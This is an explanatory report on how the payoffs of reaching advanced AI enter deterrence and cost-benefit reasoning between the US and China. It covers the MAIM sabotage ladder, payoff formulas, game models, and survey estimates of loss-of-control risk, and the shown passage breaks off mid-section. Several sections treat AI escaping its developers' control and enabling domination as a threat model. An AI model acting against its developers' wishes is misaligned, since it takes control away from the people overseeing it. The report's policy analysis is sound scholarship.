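# How the Payoffs of Reaching Advanced AI Enter Deterrence and Cost-Benefit Reasoning Between Rivals

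## The deterrence calculation and what goes into it

Deterrence means dissuading a party from an action by threatening consequences that would outweigh the gains. States practised it long before nuclear weapons existed, but most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on it to keep the other from attacking. Since about 2024, strategists and AI researchers have applied the same reasoning to states' attempts to build AI so capable that its owner could dominate every rival. Some write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the economic and military thinking that people do. Others write about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, since AI that can do AI research could help build its successors.

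The rivals in these discussions are nearly always the United States and China. A government that wants to stop its rival's AI project with a threat must estimate how much the project is worth to the rival, because the threat will fail if the threatened harm is smaller than the gain the rival expects. The threatened government must also consider where it would stand if it held back and its rival did not. Both have to rely on estimates, because no state has yet built a superintelligence or gone to war over one.

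### Denial and punishment

A threat can deter by denial, which means making the unwanted action fail, or by punishment, which means inflicting wider harm whether or not the action succeeds. Troops dug in along a border threaten an invader with denial, while a promise of sanctions or nuclear retaliation threatens punishment. *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021), a survey of the field by an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, reports that most classic studies rate denial as more reliable. Forces already in place are hard to misread. Punishment lies in the future and often carries risks for the punisher, so an aggressor can convince itself that the defender will back down.

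Mazarr puts most weight on what the threatened leaders believe. A real capability will not deter them if they do not believe it exists. They also weigh aggression against their other options. Japan's leaders attacked a stronger opponent in 1941 because they thought the alternative was national ruin. Even a severe threat that its targets believe can therefore fail if they think giving in would be worse.

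### The MAIM proposal

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the best-known application of these ideas to AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In this standoff, states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

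Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that races for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If the developers lose control, meaning that the AI acts against their wishes and they cannot stop it, every state is in danger. If they keep control, the winner can decide whether the other states survive. Rivals have reason to stop the project either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could do so fairly easily. A state that sees this coming should expect its project to fail and should not start.

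The means of stopping a rival's AI project form an escalation ladder. Espionage comes first, then covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Next come open cyberattacks on power plants or chip cooling systems, followed by physical attacks on datacentres. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. The lower rungs are denial, but somewhere near the top the ladder shifts to punishment. Much of the later argument about MAIM concerns how soon a state would have to climb that far.

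Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM is already the default condition and does not need a treaty. They argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would add years and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. To maintain the standoff, they think rivals should make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the opening of a war. They also want rivals to build large datacentres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from a datacentre serving ordinary customers. The standoff is meant to give states time to work out how to verify one another's conduct, not to last for decades.

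The scheme depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, and they may not. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the narrow range of security the scheme would require, tight enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups but loose enough for a rival government to monitor projects and interfere.

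### Seven conditions

A month after the proposal came a systematic test of it, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The essay builds on Mazarr's work and turns it into a checklist. Deterrence succeeds, on this account, when:

1. the rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line;
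2. the threatener can monitor that line;
3. the threatener can communicate it clearly;
4. the rival believes that the threatener is able to act;
5. the rival believes that the threatener is willing to act;
6. the potency of the threat exceeds the rival's potential net gains;
7. the rival responds well enough to costs and benefits.

MIRI illustrates the framework with Taiwan, where the United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion. The implied red line is the start of a large-scale attack, which the invasion fleet would make easy to recognise. The threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic damage.

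A dangerous AI project can be hard to recognise. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems improve AI with no people in the loop. He expects this would take months and be visible from outside. MIRI doubts that there would be time to notice and respond. It also worries that states could approach the danger gradually, since each new model helps researchers a little more than the last and no single step looks worth an attack. That worry has become more concrete. By October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) could describe the early stages of such a feedback loop as arguably under way, given how much AI engineering already relied on AI coding agents. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to win inspection access to each other's datacentres,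 but without that access a state may be unable to tell when the threat should apply.

A threat is credible when the rival believes the threatener is able and willing to carry it out. MIRI mainly doubts the threatener's ability, because it expects sabotage to slow a project but not end it.

This is what makes the sixth condition so hard to meet. Potency is the expected cost of a threat as the threatened party sees it, and it has to outweigh whatever that party hopes to gain. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the stakes as close to total, with lasting dominance at one end and subjugation or extinction at the other. MIRI accepts this description for the sake of argument and concludes that a delay alone probably could not deter a state that believes it. The threatener would then have to add punishment, up to attacks on non-AI targets or general hostilities, and MAIM would lose the relative stability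 that makes denial attractive. The objection is strong because it does not depend on doubts about anyone's rationality. It relies only on the proposal's own account of the stakes and a guess about sabotage that may or may not be right.

Responsiveness to costs and benefits, the last item on the list, gives MAIM some support. Leaders are often risk-averse, and MIRI grants that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the odds favour going ahead. Fear could equally push them to go ahead. MIRI proposes moving the red line much earlier, to activities that outsiders can see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large datacentres. That would give up, or at least delay, some of the benefits that Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to keep.

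### The sum in one line

MIRI states the sixth condition in words. Mazarr cites a similar formula from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who defines deterrence as convincing the other side that the expected punishment outweighs the expected value of acting. The algebra below is this report's own simplification, and it makes it easier to see which beliefs matter most.

An expected value is an average weighted by probability: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its chance of happening, then add up the results. A rival can choose racing, which means developing as fast as possible, or restraint, which means slowing down or pausing for safety. Five quantities then matter, all of them as the rival sees them:

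- G, the expected value of racing if the threatener leaves the project alone;
- H, the expected value of restraint;
- q, the chance that the threatener carries out its threat;
- d, the share of G that sabotage would destroy, between 0 and 1;
- K, the cost of any punishment on top of the sabotage.

If the rival races, it keeps G with probability 1 − q. With probability q it suffers the attack and has (1 − d)G − K left. The average of the two is G − q(dG + K). Restraint brings H. The threat deters the rival when H is the larger, which rearranges to:

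**q(dG + K) > G − H**

The left side is the potency of the threat, with dG for denial and K for punishment. The right side is the net gain from racing. MIRI lists credibility separately from potency. Here, credibility enters through q, as does the monitoring of red lines, because a threatener that cannot see the project will not attack it. Zero is the present state of affairs. The formula assumes that wrecking the project returns the rival to zero, so if the rival would end up worse off than today, the extra loss belongs in K.

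Suppose G is 100 and H is 40, so that the threat's potency, meaning the loss the rival expects from it, must exceed 60. Sabotage that destroys 30 per cent of the project's value is too weak to deter on its own, even if it is certain. Sabotage that destroys 90 per cent, and that the rival thinks 80 per cent likely, has a potency of 72 and deters without any punishment. The weaker sabotage can also deter if the threatener adds a punishment of 100 and the rival sees even odds of an attack, since half of 130 is 65. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and Hendrycks and colleagues is about the product of q and d. The Hendrycks proposal assumes that rivals would very probably act and would largely succeed. MIRI thinks d is low, in which case the punishment, K, has to be large.

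A larger prize does not necessarily make denial less effective. With no punishment, and as long as G is positive, the condition reduces to qd > 1 − H/G, which depends only on how the payoff of restraint compares with that of racing. Multiplying both G and H by ten therefore leaves a threat of sabotage equally effective. A punishment does not grow with the prize, so the 100 that was enough to change the outcome above would be far too little if G were 1,000 and H were 400.

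H is the term most easily overlooked in discussions of deterrence, and it can change. If the threatener keeps racing, a rival that holds back may end up under the threatener's power or die in a disaster the threatener causes. Suppose this cuts H from 40 to 10. The loss from the threat must now exceed 90, so neither of the two threats that worked before is enough. A state that races while threatening its rival for racing therefore weakens its own threat. It can also raise H. Mazarr argues that threats succeed best alongside reassurance and concessions, which make the alternative to aggression more bearable. An offer to share the benefits of AI would be such a concession.

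For a threat to deter, the target must also believe that restraint will spare it the harm, as Mazarr notes, following the strategist Thomas Schelling. If China expected the United States to sabotage its datacentres whatever it did, the expected damage would reduce H as well as G, and the threat would not deter it. Inspections that tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one can therefore support deterrence by helping the United States limit its sabotage to dangerous projects.

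### What the rival is valuing

G and H each average over several outcomes, good and bad, and the literature disagrees about what some of those outcomes are worth.

The prospect of dominance drives the race. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a lesser kind, in which a state can subdue its adversaries but nuclear deterrence still holds, from a complete monopoly on power that also overturns the nuclear balance. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the complete kind requires a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could match a gradual one. They also warn, as most accounts of winning do not, that whoever controlled such an AI would hold enormous power at home as well as abroad, so a democracy that won the race might not remain one.

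Analyses differ on whether coming second is a benefit or a calamity. A RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), assigns the second country a positive payoff because it can adopt the technology once someone else has built it, which makes AGI partly a shared benefit. Katzke and Futerman examine the case for racing on its own assumptions, under which a rival's superintelligence threatens everyone else's survival and coming second means subordination. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the winner's advantage as a parameter that runs from 0, where winning brings no special advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Raising this parameter widens the gap between G and H for any state that expects its rival to keep racing.

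War can enter the sum through both G and K. G includes the possibility that a race causes a war without any deliberate threat, for instance by making each side fear that the balance of power is about to shift, as Rendall and colleagues warn. K includes the possibility that an attack on the project leads to war.

Unlike the other outcomes, loss of control endangers both the developer and its rival. Roussel and colleagues therefore call it a public cost, and they let its size exceed the value of a safe win. This cost lowers G for any state that races. It also lowers H whenever the other side is racing, since restraint does not protect a country from someone else's runaway AI.

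G is the expected value of these outcomes. Suppose a state sees a 50 per cent chance of a win worth 250, a 40 per cent chance of coming second at no net gain or loss, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control, which it values at −250. G is then 125 − 25, or the 100 used above. If the state instead valued loss of control at −1,250, with the same probabilities, G would fall to zero, and a state that valued restraint at 40 would hold back without any threat.

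### Two games

Because H depends on what the other side does, neither state can finish its calculation alone. Game theorists study such situations mathematically and look for stable outcomes called Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would each rather be together than at their own favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory does not predict which one the friends will reach.

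Two games come up often in writing on the AI race, and a 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, illustrates both with nuclear weapons. The first is the prisoner's dilemma. Building an arsenal lowers a state's payoff by 1. If only one state builds, it can take 2 from the other. If both build, they end up in a standoff, each 1 worse off. Each cell of the table lists the first state's payoff, then the second's.

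| | Second state refrains | Second state builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First state refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **First state builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Building raises a state's payoff by 1 whether or not its rival builds. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to build, which leaves both worse off than if neither had.

The second game is the stag hunt, also called a coordination game or trust dilemma. Its name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. In the post's version, two sides that already have nuclear weapons choose whether to use them. A state that strikes first still suffers retaliation, but its strike weakens that retaliation.

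| | Second state refrains | Second state strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **First state refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **First state strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Here a state prefers to refrain if it expects the other to refrain, and to strike if it expects a strike. Peace and war are both equilibria. Both sides prefer peace, but suspicion that the other will strike can lead them to war.

In the AI race, restraint corresponds to refraining, and racing corresponds to building or striking. The two columns of each table then give different values of G and H. In the arsenal game, G − H is 1 in both columns, so any threat with an expected penalty above 1 would make refraining the better choice whatever the other side did. The threat would have to stay in force, because the incentive to defect returns as soon as it lapses. In the stag hunt, a state that trusts its rival has nothing to gain from defecting,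 so verification is the useful measure because it gives each side grounds for that trust. Abraham and colleagues name the prisoner's dilemma in their title, while Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues find that either game is possible, depending largely on how bad the two governments think losing control would be.

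## How analysts value getting there first

A state's estimate of G, the expected value of racing, depends heavily on what it thinks a win would bring. Predictions in the literature range from a brief commercial head start to permanent control over every other country, and which one people accept affects the policy they favour. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage, meaning that the first state to reach AGI would gain much more than the second, recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting through the government's usual procedures.

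### The case for a near-total prize

The highest payoff on the scale is a decisive strategic advantage. Much of the literature uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires a lead big enough for "complete world domination". Several more things have to happen before a better AI model produces such a lead, and a sceptic can doubt any of them.

First, AI has to speed up AI research. If each generation of models helps to build the next one faster, a process often called an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could become a lead of many generations. This assumes that the gains do not shrink too quickly from one round to the next and that rivals cannot copy the results while the process runs. If Rendall and colleagues are right that the loop has arguably begun, it is still unclear how far and how fast it will go.

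Next, the leader has to turn research into weapons. *Against racing to AGI*, which lays out the case for racing before arguing against it, describes how this is expected to happen. AGI automates most labour, large groups of AI systems speed up science and industry, and the resulting technological superiority becomes military superiority. Someone still has to manufacture what the AI designs, so the argument assumes that factories and robots can keep up, or that the decisive weapons need little manufacturing, as with cyberattacks.

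The leader must then deal with its rival's nuclear forces, since a country that can still destroy the leader's cities is hard to dominate. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which one nation's technological lead is so large that it could disable other countries' militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, with minimal retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI could help by improving the analysis of intelligence to reveal where missiles and submarines are, and that autonomous weapons could hit command systems very quickly. This step assumes almost perfect success against an opponent with strong reason to take precautions.

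Economic growth might produce a similar outcome without a war. If AI can do nearly all work and a country can add AI workers by building more computers, the size of its human population no longer limits its growth. A leading country that grew much faster than all others for twenty years could outspend them combined.

The whole argument depends on the assumptions that the winner will stay in control of its AI and will be willing to use its advantage before it fades. If a government could disarm its rival next year but would never start a war to do it, its advantage may be much less valuable than the word "decisive" suggests.

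### When a small lead compounds

Researchers have modelled the economic route most carefully. The RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates a leading and a following economic bloc that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for hardware. Copying and slow construction counteract these effects.

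Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. In about a fifth of them, the system was stable and the follower caught up. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. With a gap that size, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income on it each year. The remaining runs also diverged, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years.

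Whether AI progress was self-reinforcing mattered far more than the length of the head start. Progress was self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. A three-month lead ended in a hundredfold gap in 39 to 46 per cent of runs, depending on how quickly investment responded, and a two-year lead did so in 58 to 62 per cent.

These percentages depend on the range of feedback strengths Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. The simulation drew feedback strength evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, where values above zero mean a technological lead tends to widen by itself. Five in eight draws were therefore self-reinforcing before the simulation began. A narrower range would have produced much less dominance.

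The top of that range also rests on a guess about copying. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress doubles the effective computing power available to AI about every six months, which is a growth rate of roughly 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms. Automating AI research might make this four times as fast, an increase of three times the original rate. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives imitation:

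**0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5**

If rivals copied everything, the 0.25 would be zero and there would be no feedback. Nobody has measured this number for automated AI research, and different estimates of it account for much of the disagreement about the prize.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A strong package of measures to restrict the leader's computing power and slow its growth prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases where progress did not feed on itself, but in only 12 per cent of cases where it did. A government that believes progress will feed on itself therefore has a reason to act early, even though it will have the least evidence for that belief then.

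### The case for a smaller prize

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but they doubt it would overwhelm one whose AI was slightly worse. If capability comes in levels, level 30 may dominate level 15 without dominating level 29. The first state to reach AGI would then also need a long lead to overwhelm its rivals, and they have several ways to shorten that lead.

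A rival can catch up through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one, sometimes through ordinary paid access. It can also steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On a widely used five-level security scale, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Sabotage could also slow the leader. An intelligence explosion would not necessarily preserve the leader's advantage, because very fast development makes loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use.

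Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express these doubts as simple scores. They give mutual restraint a 3 and holding back alone a 0. A believer in dominance would give racing alone a 4, which makes racing attractive whatever the rival does. They lower it to 3, so a state whose rival holds back no longer gains by racing. They intend only the order of the scores to count, but if racing alone remained even slightly better than mutual restraint, racing would again be the better choice in every case. Their argument therefore works only if the doubts about dominance remove that advantage entirely, and they describe those doubts as inconclusive.

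Competition between US and Chinese AI companies provides some evidence of how long leads last. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, put the American lead in frontier models at two to three months in spring 2026, down from an assumed year or more, despite US controls on chip exports. Such estimates compare released models and leave out any that companies keep in-house.

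In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips and China had about 15 per cent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. A country with less computing power can match its rival's best model and still be unable to run as many copies of it. If the economic and military gains come from AI workers, a stolen model would give China the same kind of worker, but far fewer of them than the United States could run. Segal also warns that self-improving AI, combined with rising costs, could leave the followers further behind.

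A lead of a few months is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the prize for reaching advanced AI first is small. It shows that rivals have so far kept up by copying, while people still led most AI research. In Sytsma's simulations, a three-month head start was often enough once AI progress began to speed itself up.

### From capability to power

Even a long lead in AI must be turned into other advantages, such as military or economic strength, before it influences other governments. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, offers a framework for explaining how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. The winner of the technical race could still lose ground if it spent enormous sums on a capability that its army or industries were slow to use.

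The United States may have this difficulty. The Cipher Brief piece says that certifying a model for the US military can take more than a year, and that armed forces need models suited to particular tasks more than they need the best one. China has more than half of the world's industrial robot installations. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and AGI counted, but that Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. An American estimate of the prize may therefore be a poor guide to the value Beijing places on it.

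Historical cases suggest that a technological lead turns into power slowly, though the gains can still be large. OpenAI argues in a February 2026 paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock that let navigators work out their longitude. Its makers built it for commerce, but it soon helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. *National Power After AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares such technologies to changes in the natural environment, because states gain or lose depending on how well their resources and institutions happen to fit and how well they adapt. Railways, for example, favoured countries with the materials for steel, regardless of where the inventors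 lived.

Nuclear weapons set a harder limit on the value of getting there first. If a surprise attack destroyed 98 per cent of a country's 300 warheads, six would be left, and few governments would accept six nuclear explosions in exchange for victory. The attacker would also have to be confident of the result beforehand, even though it could never rehearse the operation against the real target. Meanwhile, its rival could disperse its missiles, build more or prepare to launch at the first warning.

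Those precautions are themselves dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that fears for its arsenal may move towards hair-trigger alert, and that merely believing its enemy can find its weapons might be enough to cause this. AI that tracked submarines well, but not well enough to deliver dominance, would still raise the risk of nuclear war. As long as some weapons would survive an attack, a winner can expect at most the lesser kind of dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which leaves nuclear deterrence in place.

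### What the trillions measure

Dollar estimates seem to offer a firmer basis. Abraham and colleagues open their study of the race with estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. They cite a 2023 report by the consulting firm McKinsey, whose *The economic potential of generative AI* contains the components of these figures.

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, accounts for $6.1 to $7.9 trillion. McKinsey reached that range by valuing 63 business uses at $2.6 to $4.4 trillion, adding the value of the time AI could save across other knowledge work, and removing the overlap. Older kinds of AI and data analysis, such as forecasting and optimisation, account for the other $11 to $17.7 trillion. About two-thirds of the figure that opens a study of AGI therefore comes from technology that was familiar before ChatGPT.

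Another figure used is the value of white-collar labour in the United States, about $9 trillion a year. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a commentary, disputes that the first company to build AGI will capture roughly that much, a belief it describes as common among heads of AI companies and their investors.

| Annual figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $2.6–4.4 trillion | McKinsey | 63 business uses of generative AI, worldwide |
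| $6.1–7.9 trillion | McKinsey | Those uses plus time saved in other knowledge work |
| $11–17.7 trillion | McKinsey | Older AI and data analysis, worldwide |
| $17.1–25.6 trillion | Abraham and colleagues, citing McKinsey | The sum of the two rows above |
| About $9 trillion | *The AGI Windfall Mirage* | The value of US white-collar labour |

None of these figures measures the value of winning a race to AGI. McKinsey estimated the potential value of generative AI with its 2023 capabilities. In its scenarios, half of 2023's work activities become automated at some point between 2030 and 2060. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a break with existing AI that brings materially different payoffs, so by their definition the McKinsey figure measures something else. This matters little for their model, which represents the prize only as a variable, A.

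The wage figure has a different fault. It counts what employers now pay people, but a seller of AI labour could collect that much only if it had no competitors. If there were several sellers, the price would fall and most of the saving would go to customers, many of them in other countries.

Some economic work addresses AGI directly. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares growth when AI only assists workers with growth when autonomous agents match people and can replicate themselves. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) measures payoffs in a US-China game by economic growth. But both papers still measure income, which is a poor proxy for dominance.

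Power is relative. If AI doubled the American and Chinese economies together, both countries would be much richer, but neither would have gained on the other. A worldwide total doesn't show how the gains are divided. Conversely, nuclear weapons add almost nothing to national income, but they changed what the states that had them could demand and refuse. An AI system that could disable an enemy's air defences might likewise add nothing to output and still be worth more to military planners than a decade of economic growth.

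Prices also depend on arrangements that a rival's dominance could end. An estimate of next decade's income assumes that a country will still own its factories and write its own laws, but a race for a decisive strategic advantage puts both at stake. Analysts can't infer the value of keeping them from insurance prices, because no market sells insurance against conquest. Even Sytsma, whose simulations produce hundredfold differences in income, says that economic dominance of this kind does not imply that the leader can compel others by force.

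### What second place is worth

Knowing the size of the prize, even if someone could measure it, would not be enough to tell how strongly a state should want to race. Abraham and colleagues use A for the first country's payoff and B for the second's. A covers the benefits of both developing and using AGI, discounted for time and uncertainty, while B covers only the benefits of adopting it.

Suppose a state has a chance p of coming first if it races and a smaller chance r if it shows restraint. Racing is worth pA + (1 − p)B, and restraint is worth rA + (1 − r)B. Leaving aside any difference in safety, the gain from racing is:

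**(p − r)(A − B)**

A state's gain from racing is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If first place is worth 250 and racing raises the chance of winning from 20 to 50 per cent, the gain is 15 when second place is worth 200, 75 when it is worth nothing, and 150 when it means subjugation, which the state values at −250. The incentive to race varies tenfold although the prize is the same. A bigger prize need not increase the incentive, since the gain is again 15 if first place is worth 750 and second place 700.

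The gap between A and B narrows when a rival can steal or imitate the winner's model. A falls because the winner's monopoly is short, and B rises because the loser soon has the technology too. The narrower gap makes a threat of sabotage more likely to work, because the threatened state gives up less by holding back. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website Kritik Bakış, predicts that China's decision to race or hold back will depend partly on how hard Beijing thinks it would be to catch up.

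Second place could even turn out better than first. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), argues that the winner would receive benefits over many years but also bear continuing costs from accidents, misuse and social disruption. The winner would also have to recover the expense of the race. A runner-up that managed the costs slightly better could overtake it, which Jackson illustrates with a 5 per cent cost advantage.

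The time a runner-up needs to overtake the winner depends on the size of the costs. Suppose AI brings the winner benefits of 100 a year and costs of 90, a net gain of 10. A runner-up that starts five years later with costs 5 per cent lower gains 14.5 a year and draws level after about 16 years. If the winner's costs are only 10 a year, the same 5 per cent saving is worth 0.5 a year, and the runner-up needs about 900 years. Jackson's argument is therefore strong if AI accidents cancel out most of the benefits, and close to irrelevant if they do not. It also leaves out extreme outcomes, including the lasting dominance that worries most advocates of racing.

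A state can try to improve its own outcome if it finishes second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy they call AGI Rideout, in which the United States makes its AI sector more resilient and develops ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. They present it as an alternative to an all-out race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". In the formula, this strategy raises B for the United States and lowers A for China, because an AI lead is less useful against a prepared opponent.

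The leader can also raise B for its rival by promising to share the technology or to leave the rival's government alone. But the promise has to hold after the race is over, and the larger the advantage the leader expects to win, the less anyone could do to enforce it. A larger expected advantage therefore makes the promise less believable, even though the rival needs it more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible when a state will not or cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI for domination.

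## How loss of control is priced

Loss of control is the worst outcome in most of these calculations. To include it in G, the expected value of racing, a state has to multiply its probability by its severity. Thousands of people have offered opinions on the probability. Fewer have tried to say how bad loss of control would be compared with losing the race, although a tenfold error in severity distorts the expected loss as much as a tenfold error in probability.

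### What AI researchers answered

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the best-known probabilities. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About half estimated the probability that AI would one day cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome, and the rest estimated the probability that AI would cause it within the next hundred years.

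The median answer was 10 per cent for the control question and 5 per cent for the other two. All respondents also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad (the example was human extinction). The median for the extremely bad category was 5 per cent. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38 per cent on the five-way question to 51 per cent on the control question.

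The higher answer to the control question is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The two groups also differed less than their medians suggest, with 47 per cent of respondents answering 10 per cent or above on the general question and 51 per cent on the control question. That difference was enough to move the median from one round number to the next, so a government that used the control question's median would calculate twice the expected loss it would get from the general question's.

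The choice between mean and median matters even more. The mean answer to the general question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. A planner who wants the typical researcher's opinion should use the median, while one who thinks any respondent might be right, and gives them all equal weight, should use the mean.

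The survey has critics, as the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and one worry is that alarmed researchers were more willing to do so. Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 per cent median. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also means that many respondents had barely considered the problem. Grace advises treating the answers as rough estimates.

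### How the spread changes the sum

A government choosing whether to race or hold back needs to know the risk under each choice, and none of those questions separates the two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

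A state could take the difference, 8 percentage points, as a first guess at how much risk racing adds. The guess would be crude, because one state's choice only partly determines how fast the whole field moves and the question leaves out a takeover that most people survive.

Individuals disagree far more widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 debate between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 20 per cent. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years, but only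 if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure therefore applies to something like a race, and does not show how much safer restraint would be.

The table shows how this spread affects G for the state in the earlier example, for which a win is worth 250 and second place nothing. Only the chance and size of loss of control vary, and the chances of winning and coming second stay in a ratio of five to four.

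| Whose estimate | Chance | G if disaster is −250 | G if disaster is −2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | 138 | 136 |
| AI researchers, median, 2023 | 5% | 119 | 7 |
| AI experts, fast progress, 2026 | 10% | 100 | −125 |
| AI researchers, mean, 2023 | 16.2% | 76 | −289 |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% | 61 | −389 |
| Irving | 50% | −56 | −1,181 |

If restraint is worth 40, as before, a sceptic will want to race even if the disaster is ten times worse than first assumed. Someone who accepts the researchers' median will race if the disaster is as bad as first assumed, but hold back if it is ten times worse. The comparison is rough, because the people in the table were estimating different events and few of them had a race in mind.

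Roussel and colleagues' model assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for a state that races and wins, and none for a state that pauses. They note that the median for extinction is about 5 per cent but that wider disasters are likelier, citing the 38 to 51 per cent of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance and an older survey in which respondents gave 31 per cent to bad or extremely bad outcomes. It is hard to derive 15 per cent from these figures. The share of people who think a disaster at least 10 per cent likely is not itself a probability of disaster. The mean answer of 16.2 per cent would have been better support. Since they assign no risk to a pause, they also attribute all 15 percentage points to racing, which is nearly twice the difference between the forecasters' slow and fast scenarios.

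### Multiples of the prize

Roussel and colleagues measure the loss relative to the prize. A safe win is worth 1 and loss of control is worth −C. Unlike an influential earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, theirs allows C to be greater than 1.

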